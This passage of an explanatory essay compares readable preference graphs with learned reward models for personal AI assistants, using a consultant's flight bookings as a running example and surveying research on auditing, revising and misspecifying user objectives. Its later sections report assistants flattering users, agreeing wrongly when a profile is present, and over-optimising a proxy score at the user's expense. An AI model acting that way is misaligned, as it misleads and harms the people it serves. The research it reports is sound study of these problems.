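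Researchers already use tests of this kind to check whether a model's explanation of its own answer is faithful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes tests that insert a random word into a prompt and tests that change one feature of a question at a time. It criticises the random insertions because the words are often unimportant and can make the sentence incoherent. An auditor can avoid both problems by changing a node that is decisive in the graph.

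The change also has to leave the user's other preferences intact. This is easy in a graph but harder in a written profile, where a model asked to remove one preference may reword others. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) checked this for edits to shoppers' colour and clothing preferences. Two language models judged that at least 98% of the edits of each type preserved the rest of the profile.

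### Do assistants follow what is written?

No published experiment appears to have run the node-change test on a means-end hierarchy, but several have changed a written profile and measured the effect. *SteerEval* (Zhou, Turnbull and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write a profile of each user from 50 films the user had rated, then added a sentence saying, for instance, that the user does not want to see films where the dog dies. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 100 films against the old and new profiles. Half of the films fitted the topic of the added sentence.

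Across 94 topics, rankings usually moved in the requested direction. Films on a topic rose for 89 topics when the sentence was a request for more of them, and fell for 76 when it was a request for fewer. But the changes were small. The chance that a film on the topic ranked above one off it rose by an average of 4.8 percentage points after requests for more and fell by an average of 2.7 after requests for fewer.

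The response was weak because the model often lacked the knowledge to apply the preference, not because it ignored the profile. Once the researchers told it which films involved the topic, the average changes grew to 13 and 17 points. A flight assistant could fail the node-change test in the same way if it gave weight to bedtime but lacked the flight's landing time, so an auditor should check which facts the assistant had before concluding that it disregards the graph.

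Zhou and colleagues also tried a ranker that turns each text into a list of numbers and looks for films whose numbers resemble the profile's. Adding "does not want" to the profile raised the unwanted films in the ranking by 4.7 points. Zhou and colleagues suspect that any mention of a topic, even a negative one, makes the profile more similar to films about it. An assistant that searched for flights this way might return more flights with connections when a user asks for "no missed connections".

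The evidence from Meta's system is stronger because it comes from real users. On the day people added interests, they received a matching video for an average of 79.6% of those interests. Some of those videos would have appeared anyway, so Guo and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions of the system that skipped some or all of the steps that act on added interests. Skipping all of those steps cut same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points, on a slightly narrower measure, so the added interests do affect what people see.

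The readable entries are far from the only influence on recommendations. Guo and colleagues say that the readable layer does not expose the recommender's entire internal state. They report that videos matching added interests made up at least 5% of recommendations, a low threshold, for 82.6% of eligible users. A node-change test can show that an entry matters, but not how much of the assistant's behaviour comes from sources that nobody can read.

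*Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that many general-purpose language models failed to recall and follow a user's preferences unprompted in open-ended tasks. Even capable models did worse when the conversation was longer or the user had expressed the preference less directly. A large graph placed at the start of a long conversation may therefore have less effect than the same graph placed just before a booking.

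But putting a profile right before a question can have effects that none of its entries describe. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), models wrongly agreed with users about 7 percentage points more often when the profile was placed there. The rate rose in all 14 models, whereas a profile that did not match the user had little effect or reduced it. The flight graph contains no instruction to flatter the consultant, but including it might make the assistant less willing to point out that a 25-minute connection is unrealistic. An auditor should therefore also ask questions whose answers should not depend on the graph, and compare the answers with and without it.

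An assistant is sometimes right not to follow the profile. If the consultant says "book the direct one, my partner is doing bedtime tonight", that request should override the graph. *Beyond Preference Following* (2026) builds this into its scoring for writing tasks. Depending on the request, a model should follow the user's stored writing preferences, balance them against the task or set them aside. The benchmark counts it as a failure if an irrelevant preference shows up in the text.

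If ordinary code calculates the scores from the graph, the auditor can confirm the weights and links by reading the code. The test is still useful for any part a language model handles.

### Inside a learned model

A reward model has no entries to open, so researchers have looked for ways to put names to its numbers or to the data behind them. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, analyse the comparisons that developers use to train reward models. Their method, WIMHF, works in three steps:

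1. A network called a sparse autoencoder expresses the difference between two responses through a few features out of a possible 32, with about four active at a time.
2. A language model looks at examples where a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model checks the description on new examples.
3. A regression estimates how much each feature raises or lowers a response's chance of winning, allowing for length.

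Across seven datasets, these features achieved on average 67% of a reward model's improvement over chance in predicting people's choices. A reader of the descriptions would miss the remaining third. Some raters also explained their choices in writing, and 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for inactive features.

The descriptions can still mislead. In one dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that this was probably because sustainability had little to do with what the users had asked. An auditor might instead conclude that the raters didn't care about the environment, although 75% of them placed themselves on the political left or in the centre. The feature shows what people rejected but not why, as with "direct" in the consultant's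 log.

WIMHF describes training data rather than how a finished reward model works, but its findings can be used to test how the data affect a model. In another dataset, from a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, raters tended to vote against refusals even when the request was harmful. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 clearest examples and trained a reward model on the changed data. Its accuracy on a safety test was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for a model trained on the original labels, and its other abilities did not decline.

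Other researchers put named features inside the reward model. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes SARM, a model whose features include one for ethical considerations and another for calculation and programming. But a label is only useful if it predicts when the feature is active. Wang and colleagues tested this on their own data and found a correlation of 0.09 for SARM and 0.38 for their own model, whose sparse experts specialise in different kinds of question. Even at 0.38, the labels leave most of the variation unexplained.

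Wang and colleagues also ran something close to a node-change test. They trained ten experts on comparisons where the right answer depended on a quality such as clarity or creativity, then raised the weight of the expert that seemed to match each quality. At full weight, this corrected more than 60% of the examples the model had got wrong without that expert. Experts chosen at random also changed many answers, so part of the effect came from the experts being different. The matching experts did better, which suggests that the labels are informative.

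Eldagla and colleagues give a reason for caution about any such label. They used their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, to separate out the shared part of raters' preferences. They then compared it with 11 named concepts, such as confidence and fluency, which they had defined using example texts from a language model. The shared part matched seven of the concepts better than chance.

They then had two language models write examples for six concepts from identical prompts. For "repetition", the two sets of examples defined nearly unrelated, slightly opposed directions, with a similarity of −0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1. An auditor could therefore conclude that a reward model favours repetition or penalises it, depending on which model wrote the examples. "Creativity" was much more consistent, at 0.95. Using several models to define each concept would at least show which labels are unreliable.

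These results mostly describe populations, so they are more useful to an auditor checking whether a reward model favours flattery than to the consultant. The personal part of Eldagla and colleagues' model added almost nothing on real data and was unreliable even for simulated users with planted preferences. The method matched about half of these users to someone else's preferences. WIMHF did better with one narrow preference, for paragraphs over bulleted lists. It estimated that 18% of raters held this preference, against the majority, and learning each rater's preference slightly improved predictions. Because the feature has a name, a developer can personalise formatting without personalising political content.

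The closest thing to a readable learned model of one person is in *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026). A language model first lists reasons for choosing one film over another and condenses them into ten dimensions, such as emotional depth and humour. Each person then makes 20 choices, and the system fits a weight for each dimension. After every choice, some versions also show the person what the system inferred from it, such as that they love emotional films, and let them change or remove the inference.

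The researchers tested this with 449 people choosing films and 450 judging moral dilemmas. Named dimensions predicted new choices better than the same number of random ones, by 6.8 percentage points for films and 8.1 for dilemmas. People's corrections raised accuracy further in three of the four comparisons.

The exception came when people could only keep or remove inferences about films. Their corrections did not improve the predictions (−0.7 points, which could be chance), yet they clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that included the corrections. The comparison isn't exact, because Wojtowicz and colleagues retuned the model before measuring accuracy, while people had judged summaries from the original settings. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a hierarchy by how much the person it describes likes it.

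| Approach | What a person can read | Whom it describes |
|---|---|---|
| WIMHF | Named differences between responses, and how they affect choices | Mostly a population, plus individual preferences about formatting |
| Sparse experts | The kind of question each expert handles | A population, though developers can reweight the experts for a user |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | How closely shared preferences match named concepts | A population, with no reliable result for individuals |
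| Weights to words | Ten named dimensions and a weight for each | One user |
| Means-end hierarchy | Wants and the reasons for them | One user |

Of these, only the hierarchy has a place for reasons.

### How much to show, and to whom

A complete hierarchy could cover travel, meals, work and family, and few people will read all of it for a single task such as buying a plane ticket. Zhou and colleagues point out that even a written profile takes effort to read and edit, and a full rewrite, the method that worked best in their experiments, would take the most effort. Tempo's users also took longer with the hierarchical view than with the screenshots.

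Showing only some entries saves effort but could leave out the one that matters most. To choose which to show for tonight's booking, the assistant could use the node-change test, removing each node in turn, recalculating the scores and showing the nodes whose removal changes the winner. In the table above, only removing "home before bedtime" changes it, so before paying for anything, the assistant could tell the consultant, "I suggest the one-stop flight because the direct one lands after bedtime. If bedtime doesn't matter tonight, the direct flight is better." If several nodes support the same flight and no single removal changes the winner, the assistant should instead show the nodes that contribute most to that flight's score.

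The message has to come from the calculation, because a language model that has already picked a flight can easily write an equally convincing explanation from the graph, even if the graph didn't affect its choice.

Reasons also reveal more than the events behind them. A booking log shows that the consultant flies home direct on Thursdays. The graph also shows that there is a young child at home, and perhaps that the consultant gives tonight's bedtime more than twice the weight of tomorrow's meeting. An employer who runs the travel system, or a client who sees the screen, could hold that against the consultant. Wang and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that making preferences more interpretable may increase the risk of privacy leaks and misuse of sensitive information. A latent model offers only partial protection, since anyone able to query it could infer preferences by comparing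 its scores for early and late flights.

The assistant can reduce the exposure by passing on only the information each task requires. For example, it can give a booking service the latest acceptable landing time without mentioning that a child is waiting. The full graph could stay on the consultant's device, with the most personal ends hidden until the consultant asks to see them.

Auditors don't need to know the consultant's motives either. They can run the node-change test on invented users who have children, meetings and timetables, and check whether the assistant's choices follow the graphs. This would not reveal a false reason in the consultant's own graph, because only the consultant can recognise one.

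## Which is easier to revise when the user changes or the model is wrong?

The consultant will not always want the same flights. The airline may change its timetable, the child will grow up, and the consultant may take a job that doesn't involve travel. An assistant has to revise its model after each of these changes, and when the consultant finds an entry in it that was never true.

In the flight graph, each kind of change calls for a different edit:

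| What changes | Example | What to edit |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about what works | The airline moves the direct flight to an earlier time | The link from "direct flight" to "home before bedtime" |
| A means | The child is old enough to stay up late | The node "home before bedtime" and its links |
| The weight of an end | The client will decide tomorrow whether to renew the contract | The weight on being reliable at work |
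| An end | The consultant retires and stops caring about work | The node at the top, and any chain that leads only to it |

An assistant can read a new timetable by itself, but the consultant will usually have to tell it that bedtime no longer matters or that tomorrow's meeting matters more than most.

Some changes need only a new number. Suppose the child starts going to bed at nine instead of eight. The assistant changes the time and recalculates each flight's chance of getting the consultant home before then. Tonight's direct flight might go from 0% to 95%. The one-stop flight might go from 90% to only 92%, because traffic no longer matters but the connection still does. With the same weights and no change to the meeting, the direct flight now wins with a score of 0.95 to the one-stop flight's 0.88.

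Changing a means is harder when the system was built around it. Tielman (2023) observes that behaviour-support systems, which help people change their habits, typically target one behaviour and leave out its personal context. Some people who want to live more sustainably would take shorter showers, while others would rather eat less meat. A system that covers only showers can't help a user who switches to eating less meat.

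A false entry can also go unnoticed as long as it produces good advice. Chen (2026), in *Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues*, describes an agent that suggests cycling to work for the user's health, when the user cycles for the environment. If this user joined a gym, the agent might wrongly conclude that they no longer needed the bicycle.

### When bedtime stops mattering

Suppose the consultant has two other habits that depend on bedtime: sitting near the front of the plane to get off quickly, and leaving the client's office by 4:00.

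```
       family life              being reliable at work
            ^                             ^
            |                             |
   home before bedtime          no missed connections
     ^      ^      ^                      ^
     |      |      |                      |
   front  leave    +---- direct flight ---+
   seat   by 4:00
```

When the child no longer has an early bedtime, the assistant removes one node. The front seat and the 4:00 departure lose their only support, but the direct flight keeps its link to missed connections. The direct flight would then rank first tonight, as in the auditor's node-change test.

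But family life now has nothing below it. It still has a weight of 0.7, but no flight can score on it, so the assistant chooses every flight based on the meeting alone. This would be a mistake if the consultant now wanted to be home for dinner instead. Wolff and colleagues identify the same problem in their framework. If someone deletes the plan for a goal, the agent may keep recommending the goal without suggesting any way to achieve it. The assistant should ask what has replaced bedtime before removing it.

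Now consider a simple learner that only counts bookings. It has seen 20 direct flights in 20 trips. It started from a uniform prior, which means that it considered every rate of direct bookings, from never to always, equally likely. Its estimate of the chance that the next booking will be direct is:

(direct bookings + 1) / (all bookings + 2)

This gives 21/22, or about 95%. If the consultant starts choosing other flights, the estimate falls to 21/23, then 21/24, and reaches 50% (21/42) after 20 such choices, or almost five months at one trip a week.

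If a learner counts only the last 10 choices, its estimate falls to one half after just five contrary ones, because (5 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 1/2. But it would react the same way if the airline suspended the direct flight for five weeks, even though the consultant's preferences had not changed.

Both learners also depend on the consultant making contrary choices. If the assistant books the usual direct flight each week and counts its own booking as evidence, it will become more confident instead of less. And it will have to learn about the front seat and the 4:00 departure separately.

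Much of the graph's advantage in this comparison comes from the consultant's explicit correction. A language model given the statement "bedtime no longer matters" may not need contrary choices to update either, and a developer could correct the two-feature flight model by setting its weight on "home before bedtime" to zero. The graph adds a record of what else depended on bedtime. Without that record, the language model would have to infer why the consultant sits near the front.

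### Withdrawing a conclusion along with its reason

Since the 1970s, computer scientists have built programs that keep such records. Doyle's *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (1977) describes a program that stores the justifications for each belief. When someone retracts an assumption, the program updates the beliefs that depended on it. It can also trace any belief back to the assumptions that support it. Researchers now often call such a program a reason maintenance system.

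In Doyle's 1979 version, the program accepts a belief as long as at least one of its justifications holds. If none does, it stops using the belief but keeps the record. An assistant that treated wants this way could restore them later. If the consultant had a second child, bringing back the bedtime node would also bring back the front seat and the 4:00 departure.

The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List developed a related theory of preferences in *Where Do Preferences Come From?* (2013). An option has many properties, but only some of them motivate a person at a given time. Let *M* be the set of motivating properties, and *M*(*x*) those that option *x* has. The person likes *x* at least as much as *y* exactly when:

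*M*(*x*) ≥ *M*(*y*)

Here ≥ is a fixed ranking of bundles of properties. Suppose the consultant ranks "home before bedtime" above "no missed connections", and either above an empty bundle. The one-stop flight has the first property and the direct flight has the second, so the consultant prefers the one-stop flight. If getting home before bedtime stops motivating the consultant, the one-stop flight's bundle becomes empty and the consultant prefers the direct flight, although the ranking has not changed.

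Dietrich and List derive this rule by assuming that people are indifferent between options with the same motivating properties, and that a newly motivating property doesn't affect the choice between two options that both lack it. This limits what an assistant has to recheck after an edit. For example, removing bedtime from the user's values can change the choice between tonight's flights, but not between two flights that both land at midnight.

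The theory covers gaining or losing a reason, but not a change in how much a reason matters. The meeting was already a reason, and it becomes more important when the client is about to decide on the contract. An assistant would have to change that reason's weight, which means asking the consultant about the tradeoff again.

### Finding out what has changed

The assistant has to know what changed before it can make the right edit. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and the University of Twente have studied how an agent could find this out by talking to the user. In *AI Alignment Dialogues*, Chen and colleagues propose a user model that links people's goals to the values behind them and to the desires that conflict with them.

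In the first study in the 2026 thesis, 13 people in two focus groups read imagined conversations between an agent and a man called John. Most disliked it when the agent kept asking for deeper reasons, and they thought it sounded passive-aggressive or sarcastic when it acknowledged John's values. They also found it weird when the agent asked whether a lapse was a one-time exception, but the agent needs that answer to decide whether to edit the model. The participants were mostly in their twenties and only read the conversations, so people who use such an agent might react differently.

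Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2025), in *Why don't you do what you said you would?*, then compared three kinds of conversation in an experiment with 234 people. Each participant named a health goal and three situations in which they might not stick to it, and a chatbot asked about one of these. Participants then rated how completely the chatbot's summary captured their reasons, and how good the conversation was:

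| Type of question | Completeness (out of 5) | Experience (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated "why" questions, inspired by laddering | 4.12 | 4.13 |
| Open questions about other people, circumstances and values | 4.17 | 4.37 |
| The same topics, with lists of answers to choose from | 3.78 | 4.41 |

The lists produced significantly less complete summaries than the open questions on the same topics. The "why" questions gave people a significantly worse experience. Shame and guilt did not differ significantly between the groups.

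Later "why" questions were also less likely to produce new information. About 83% of answers to the first contained something new, compared with 27% of answers to the fourth. The questions revealed little about circumstances, which appeared in 13% of the new information from the first question and almost none after that. Asking about circumstances directly raised the figure to 27%. An agent needs this information to tell someone skipping the gym because of this week's deadline from someone who no longer wants to go. It could ask what was different this time, and ask why only if the answer suggests a lasting change.

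These results concern how well the chatbot collected reasons, not whether it gave better advice afterwards. Participants discussed lapses they expected, not ones that had just happened. The summary put their own answers into a template, so it isn't surprising that all three groups rated its accuracy at about 4 out of 5.

The wording of a question can introduce errors too. In *Designing Graphical User Interface To Elicit Personal Values*, Krupskis (2023) asked people to compare options, such as whether water is more socially acceptable than sugary drinks. If someone strongly agreed, the software gave water +10 and sugary drinks −10, even if the person found both acceptable. Users of this graphical interface corrected 5.3 weights on average, compared with 1.3 when the questions were about one option at a time. But users of a text version with comparisons made only 0.8 corrections, so the comparisons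 can't be the whole explanation. The evidence is also weak because it comes from a bachelor's thesis with a small sample and placeholder text in place of some p-values.

Even a clear complaint can call for different edits. If a user says "I don't want to go running because it is raining", the agent may have failed to detect the rain, or it may need to learn that the user avoids running in the rain when possible, or never runs in it. Wolff, de Boer and colleagues, in *Interactive Explanations to Resolve Misalignments in Behaviour Support Agents*, propose a conversation to find the cause:

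1. The agent explains its advice by naming the goal, the action and the relevant circumstances.
2. The user picks the part that is wrong.
3. If the agent had treated that part as certain, it shows the smallest set of entries that imply it, and the user removes the false ones.
4. If it was only an assumption, the user says what they would have wanted instead. The agent then checks whether it had ranked this alternative lower, had no rule for it, or believed that something ruled it out. The user corrects the entry responsible.

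The researchers have not yet tested this conversation with users, but Chen's thesis includes a working prototype that turns a user's answers into a graph as they talk and combines it with medical knowledge. When exercise would help, the prototype can choose between a gym visit and a walk with friends. This shows that the approach is technically feasible, but not that it improves the advice.

### Revising a latent model

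Developers can revise a learned model by retraining it on newer choices. Retraining a large model whenever one child's bedtime changes would be impractical, but personalised reward models such as VPL and LoRe avoid much of this work because only the small part specific to the user has to change.

Someone still has to decide which old choices to include. If the assistant keeps the consultant's 20 direct bookings, they will continue to count in favour of direct flights, but discarding them also removes the evidence they provide about missed connections.

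Unlearning, which is meant to remove the influence of particular training data, has the same difficulty. The consultant made each booking because of both bedtime and the meeting, so no subset of the data reflects only the obsolete reason.

Another option is to edit the model's parameters directly. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested whether edits to facts carry over to related facts. For example, a model edited to state that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also state that he is Lily-Rose Depp's brother. Existing editing methods often failed to produce such changes, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked best. The study did not test preferences, but editing one preference might similarly fail to update related ones.

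Written memory can be revised without changing the model's parameters, but the model has to recognise which notes are out of date. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on simulated histories of up to 60 conversations with users whose preferences and circumstances changed. The models had to choose which of four responses suited the user now. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1, chose correctly in only about half of cases, though current models may do much better.

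*HabitusMem* (2026) describes a memory system designed for such changes. In its main example, a user who has repeatedly rejected Penfolds wine asks for a bottle without naming a brand. An agent that retrieves only fragments, such as past purchases and a bad review, may order the wrong wine or none. HabitusMem instead maintains a set of claims about the user, revises them after new interactions, and gives the agent only those that affect the current decision.

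HabitusMem also infers the evidence for each claim, but a few rejected bottles don't show why the user avoids Penfolds. If the reason was price, a pay rise could make the claim obsolete before any new purchase contradicted it.

### When the graph goes wrong

A graph is easy to correct, but someone has to remember to correct it. The consultant is unlikely to open the assistant's settings on the first evening the child stays up late. If nobody edits the graph, it could stay wrong for years, whereas a model that learns from the consultant's choices would eventually adapt.

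An assistant could use dates to decide which preferences to recheck. OpenClaw's *user model*, a documentation page for AI agent software, describes a file that stores each preference with the date it was observed and a status such as "active". For a preference about a child's bedtime, the assistant could also record the child's age and ask again each year.

The assistant could also use the consultant's choices to detect that something is wrong. If the consultant normally accepts 95% of its suggestions and each choice is independent, two rejections in a row would happen by chance only about once in 400 times. The assistant could therefore ask after two rejections instead of waiting for 20, using the graph to help work out what to ask about.

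A preference can also remain after its original reason is gone. After years near the front of the plane, the consultant may simply like sitting there. An assistant that deleted every want without a recorded reason would start booking seats at the back. Some theories of belief revision instead ignore where beliefs came from and keep as many as new information allows. An assistant that followed them would keep booking the front seat, even if the consultant had only ever put up with it for the child's sake. A better assistant would mark the preference as unsupported and ask, "You used to sit near the front to get home for bedtime. Do you still want to?" If the consultant says yes, sitting near the front becomes an end in itself, with a small weight.

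Some edits have effects that the user didn't intend. In *Using Default Logic to Create Adaptable User Models for Behavior Support Agents*, Wolff, de Boer and colleagues list possible edits for ten kinds of mismatch between agent and user. One edit records that the user is too sick to exercise. If the agent already has a goal of exercising every day, the new entry conflicts with that goal and may delete it. A milder edit, for users who are less certain, adds an alternative to the agent's suggestions without removing the existing ones. The consultant's assistant should likewise be able to record "I can't be home tonight" without deleting bedtime.

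Two edits can also produce the same advice today but different advice later. In another example from Wolff and colleagues, an agent recommends a run, but the user's route is closed for construction. The agent could record that running is currently impossible, or remove running from the user's options. Either way, it now recommends weight training. When the route reopens, the agent can go back to recommending runs by deleting a single fact only if it made the first edit.

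A simple correction can also take a lot of work in their framework. Teaching the agent that the user doesn't run in the rain takes five separate updates. In another example, they add rest as a goal and give it priority over exercise, without attaching any conditions. The agent then recommends rest, and it would do so every day until someone added a condition.

An assistant could catch many of these mistakes by testing an edit before saving it. It could run the consultant's last 20 trips through both the old and new graphs, then ask, "This edit would have changed four of your flights and your seat on all 20 trips. Is that what you meant?"

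## Which does less harm when the objective is wrong?

An assistant can have the wrong objective in at least three ways. It can mistake a surface feature for the user's reason, leave out something the user cares about, or credit the user with an end they don't hold. For the consultant, the errors might look like this:

| Error | What the assistant believes | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Surface feature mistaken for the reason | The consultant wants direct flights | Books tonight's direct flight, which lands after bedtime |
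| Missing end | The consultant cares only about family life and work | Fills every free evening, so the consultant stops seeing friends |
| False end | The consultant wants a promotion above all | Keeps the consultant at dinner with the client |

Knowing the consultant's reasons should help most when a surface feature is misleading. A missing end is dangerous in both a hierarchy and a learned model. A false end can do more harm in a hierarchy, because many choices may depend on it, but it is also easier to find and delete there. These conclusions are based on theory and separate experiments, none of which compared a hierarchy with a learned model on the same users.

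### Mistaking a surface feature for the reason

Ashkinaze and colleagues built the Deep Value Benchmark to find out which explanation a language model favours when two fit a user's choices. In one example, a user repeatedly chooses between two AI legal assistants. The user always picks the one that avoids causing harm and sends frequent updates over the one that corrects past mistakes and sends updates only when necessary.

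The researchers then swap which assistant sends frequent updates. The model must predict whether the user will choose an assistant that avoids harm but rarely sends updates, or one that corrects mistakes and sends updates often. Predicting the harm-avoiding assistant follows the value, while predicting the one with frequent updates follows the surface feature.

The benchmark covers 11 values, including justice, tradition and avoiding harm. GPT-4o suggested the surface features, and the researchers kept 20 that people rated as shallow, widely applicable and about equally good either way. Each of the nine models answered roughly 12,000 questions, with these results:

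| Condition | Predictions that followed the value |
|---|---|
| Average of all nine models | 30% |
| Lowest model (GPT-4.1 mini) | 23% |
| Highest model (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 40% |
| After 5 examples | 31% |
| After 40 examples | 30% |
| When the user's value was tradition | 51% |
| With an instruction to follow the user's underlying values | 33% |
| With a request to reason step by step | 25% |

Larger models did no better, and in three of five comparisons the smaller model followed the value more often. Reasoning step by step may have made things worse because the models often mentioned the surface features in their written reasoning.

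The score measures only a model's default when the evidence is tied. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the value is not always reasonable, because values don't always guide people's choices. Real choices also rarely pair a value with a surface feature this completely, although the consultant's log comes close.

All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, and Ashkinaze and colleagues added no others when they revised the paper in January 2026. A limited search found no rerun on 2026 models, which may have a different default.

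A single answer to "why" could break the tie where more examples of the same kind could not, provided that people who have a reason are more likely to give it than people who don't have it. Suppose an assistant initially assigns a 30% probability that the consultant flies direct for the sake of bedtime, and a 70% probability that they just like direct flights. Suppose also that 80% of people with the bedtime reason would mention it when asked, as would 20% of the others, because it sounds respectable.

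If the consultant mentions bedtime, the chance that bedtime is the reason rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. If both groups were equally likely to mention it, the answer would not change that chance, so the doubts about self-reports matter here.

The benchmark doesn't test this directly. Its prompt instructed models to follow the user's underlying values without naming them. A separate check did name the user's value, and language models chose the matching option 95% of the time, compared with 91% for people. But that check showed no earlier choices, so no surface feature favored a different option. A direct test would show a model both the misleading choices and the user's reason.

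Robotics researchers have run a test of this kind. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained reward models on pairs of recordings from a simulated robot handling one of two cubes. The preferred recording always showed the larger cube, which also had the same colour throughout training for a given task. The researchers then swapped the colours and checked how often each reward model still scored the right recording higher:

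| Training | Picking up the larger cube | Placing the larger cube |
|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 54% | 83% |
| Both tasks, no reasons | 60% | 82% |
| Both tasks, with reasons as an extra training signal | 62% | 80% |
| Both tasks, with each preference tied to its reason | 82% | 94% |

The reason was always that the cube was larger. Adding this reason as an extra signal made little difference. The successful method split the model's representation of each recording into a part that matched the reason and a remainder, then trained the preference to depend only on the matching part. A looser version that let the preference depend partly on the remainder did little better than training without reasons. The stricter version still reached 78% on picking up the cube when only a quarter of the pairs came with a reason.

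This is good evidence that a reason can break a tie, but the conditions were easy. A script supplied the reasons, so they were always correct, and the task description already mentioned the larger cube.

The experiment also shows that a learned model can benefit from reasons without storing them in a graph. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) recommends that developers collect short explanations along with people's choices. A graph has the further advantage of keeping the reason visible to the consultant and available for other choices.

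### Leaving out an end

An assistant could know every reason behind the consultant's choice of flights and still know nothing about the consultant's friends, who rarely affect that choice. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens when an objective leaves out something a person values. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world and always wants more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point raising one attribute means lowering another. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world to score higher.

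"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if a machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective ends up at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute the objective includes, and raise its score, so it would not yet have settled.

Suppose the consultant has 12 free hours a week for friends, family and extra work. Each of these is worth the square root of the hours it gets, so later hours add less than earlier ones. The assistant manages the calendar, but its graph omits friends:

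| Friends | Family | Work | Assistant's score | Value to the consultant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| 4 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 0 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours | 4.90 | 4.90 |

At first the assistant does some good, because the consultant was neglecting family and work. After the second row, the assistant's score keeps rising while the consultant becomes worse off, so an assistant that watched only its score would miss the harm.

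Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the harm can be arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, an attribute missing from the objective must be able to fall far enough.

Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this warning is weaker than it seems, because a missing attribute may be unable to fall that far. The consultant can't spend fewer than zero hours with friends, so the value in the example never drops below 4.90. If all 12 hours had gone to friends at the start, the assistant would even have raised the value from 3.46 to 4.90. Neth also objects that the theorem excludes cases where things can only get so bad, although an incomplete objective can do harm there too.

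The result applies to a hierarchy as much as to a reward model, because it depends on what the objective leaves out, not on whether the objective is in words or numbers. The size of the harm depends on what the assistant controls. An assistant that only chooses between two flights can't do much damage to a friendship, but one that runs the user's calendar could cancel every dinner with that friend.

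A learned model may be slightly safer here because people's choices can reflect ends they never mention. If the consultant keeps turning down Thursday evening meetings to see friends, the model could learn to avoid Thursdays even if the consultant never explains why. But this only works if the model takes the day of the week into account and the assistant hasn't already filled the consultant's Thursdays.

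Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have analysed two remedies, so far only in theory. One is to leave unchanged everything the objective doesn't mention. In the calendar example, the assistant could then rearrange only the four hours that don't belong to friends. This would prevent the loss, but also the early gain from 5.66 to 6.00. The assistant would also have to notice when an evening it plans to use belongs to something missing from its graph.

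The other remedy is to revise the objective as circumstances change. At the start, one more hour is worth about 0.35 with family or at work, but only 0.18 with friends, so an objective that includes only family and work is safe for a while. Once family, work and friends each have four hours, an extra hour is worth 0.25 with any of them, and the consultant should stop the assistant or change its objective. The proof assumes that the assistant wastes nothing and makes changes slowly compared with how often the consultant checks. Monthly reviews might be too infrequent for an assistant that can rearrange the whole calendar in a minute.

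### Optimising too hard

In the lower half of the calendar table, the assistant's score rises while the person it serves becomes worse off, which is called over-optimisation. Neth reports that Gao and colleagues found similar curves in 2023 when they used reinforcement learning with a simplified reward model.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examines features of chatbot answers that learned preference models may favour, such as excessive agreement, padding and vagueness. On average, these features had a correlation of 0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. A chatbot trained to satisfy such a model could score higher by flattering its users, even if they would rather it didn't.

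In *PRISM-X* (2026), language models fine-tuned on people's preferences gave much longer answers and scored 0.5 points higher for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 10. People consistently preferred these models, but a large part of this preference disappeared when the researchers controlled for answer length.

That is weaker evidence of harm, since people may have liked the longer answers for good reasons, but it does show that training can amplify whatever earns a good rating. Gârbacea argues that pooling many people's ratings makes this worse, because averaging contradictory preferences creates accidental patterns that a model can exploit.

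A hierarchy has the same weakness wherever a learned model scores the options. If a language model judges how well a hotel serves "family life", the assistant may favour hotels that describe themselves as family-friendly. The assistant has less room to exploit the scoring when a timetable is used to check whether a plan fits bedtime.

Even a tiny error can matter if the assistant always picks the option with the highest score. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a railway junction with four possible outcomes. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. An agent that agreed about the first three but valued the crash at 1 would crash the trains.

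They prove that when people consider no outcome perfect, a single wrong value is enough to allow a catastrophe of this kind, however many outcomes there are. The theorem shows such an error is possible, not that training is likely to produce it. They also find a condition under which an objective can be catastrophic even though it depends on every attribute people value. So even a complete list of the consultant's ends would not guarantee safe bookings.

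Cross and colleagues recommend limiting how hard a system optimises. One design, the quantilizer, chooses at random from the best-scoring options instead of always taking the top one. Suppose an assistant compares 100 itineraries, and an error gives the highest score to one with an impossible five-minute connection. An assistant that always takes the top score will book it every time, while one that picks at random from the top ten will book it one time in ten. But when the scores are right, the second assistant will often pass over the best itinerary.

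### Crediting the user with a false end

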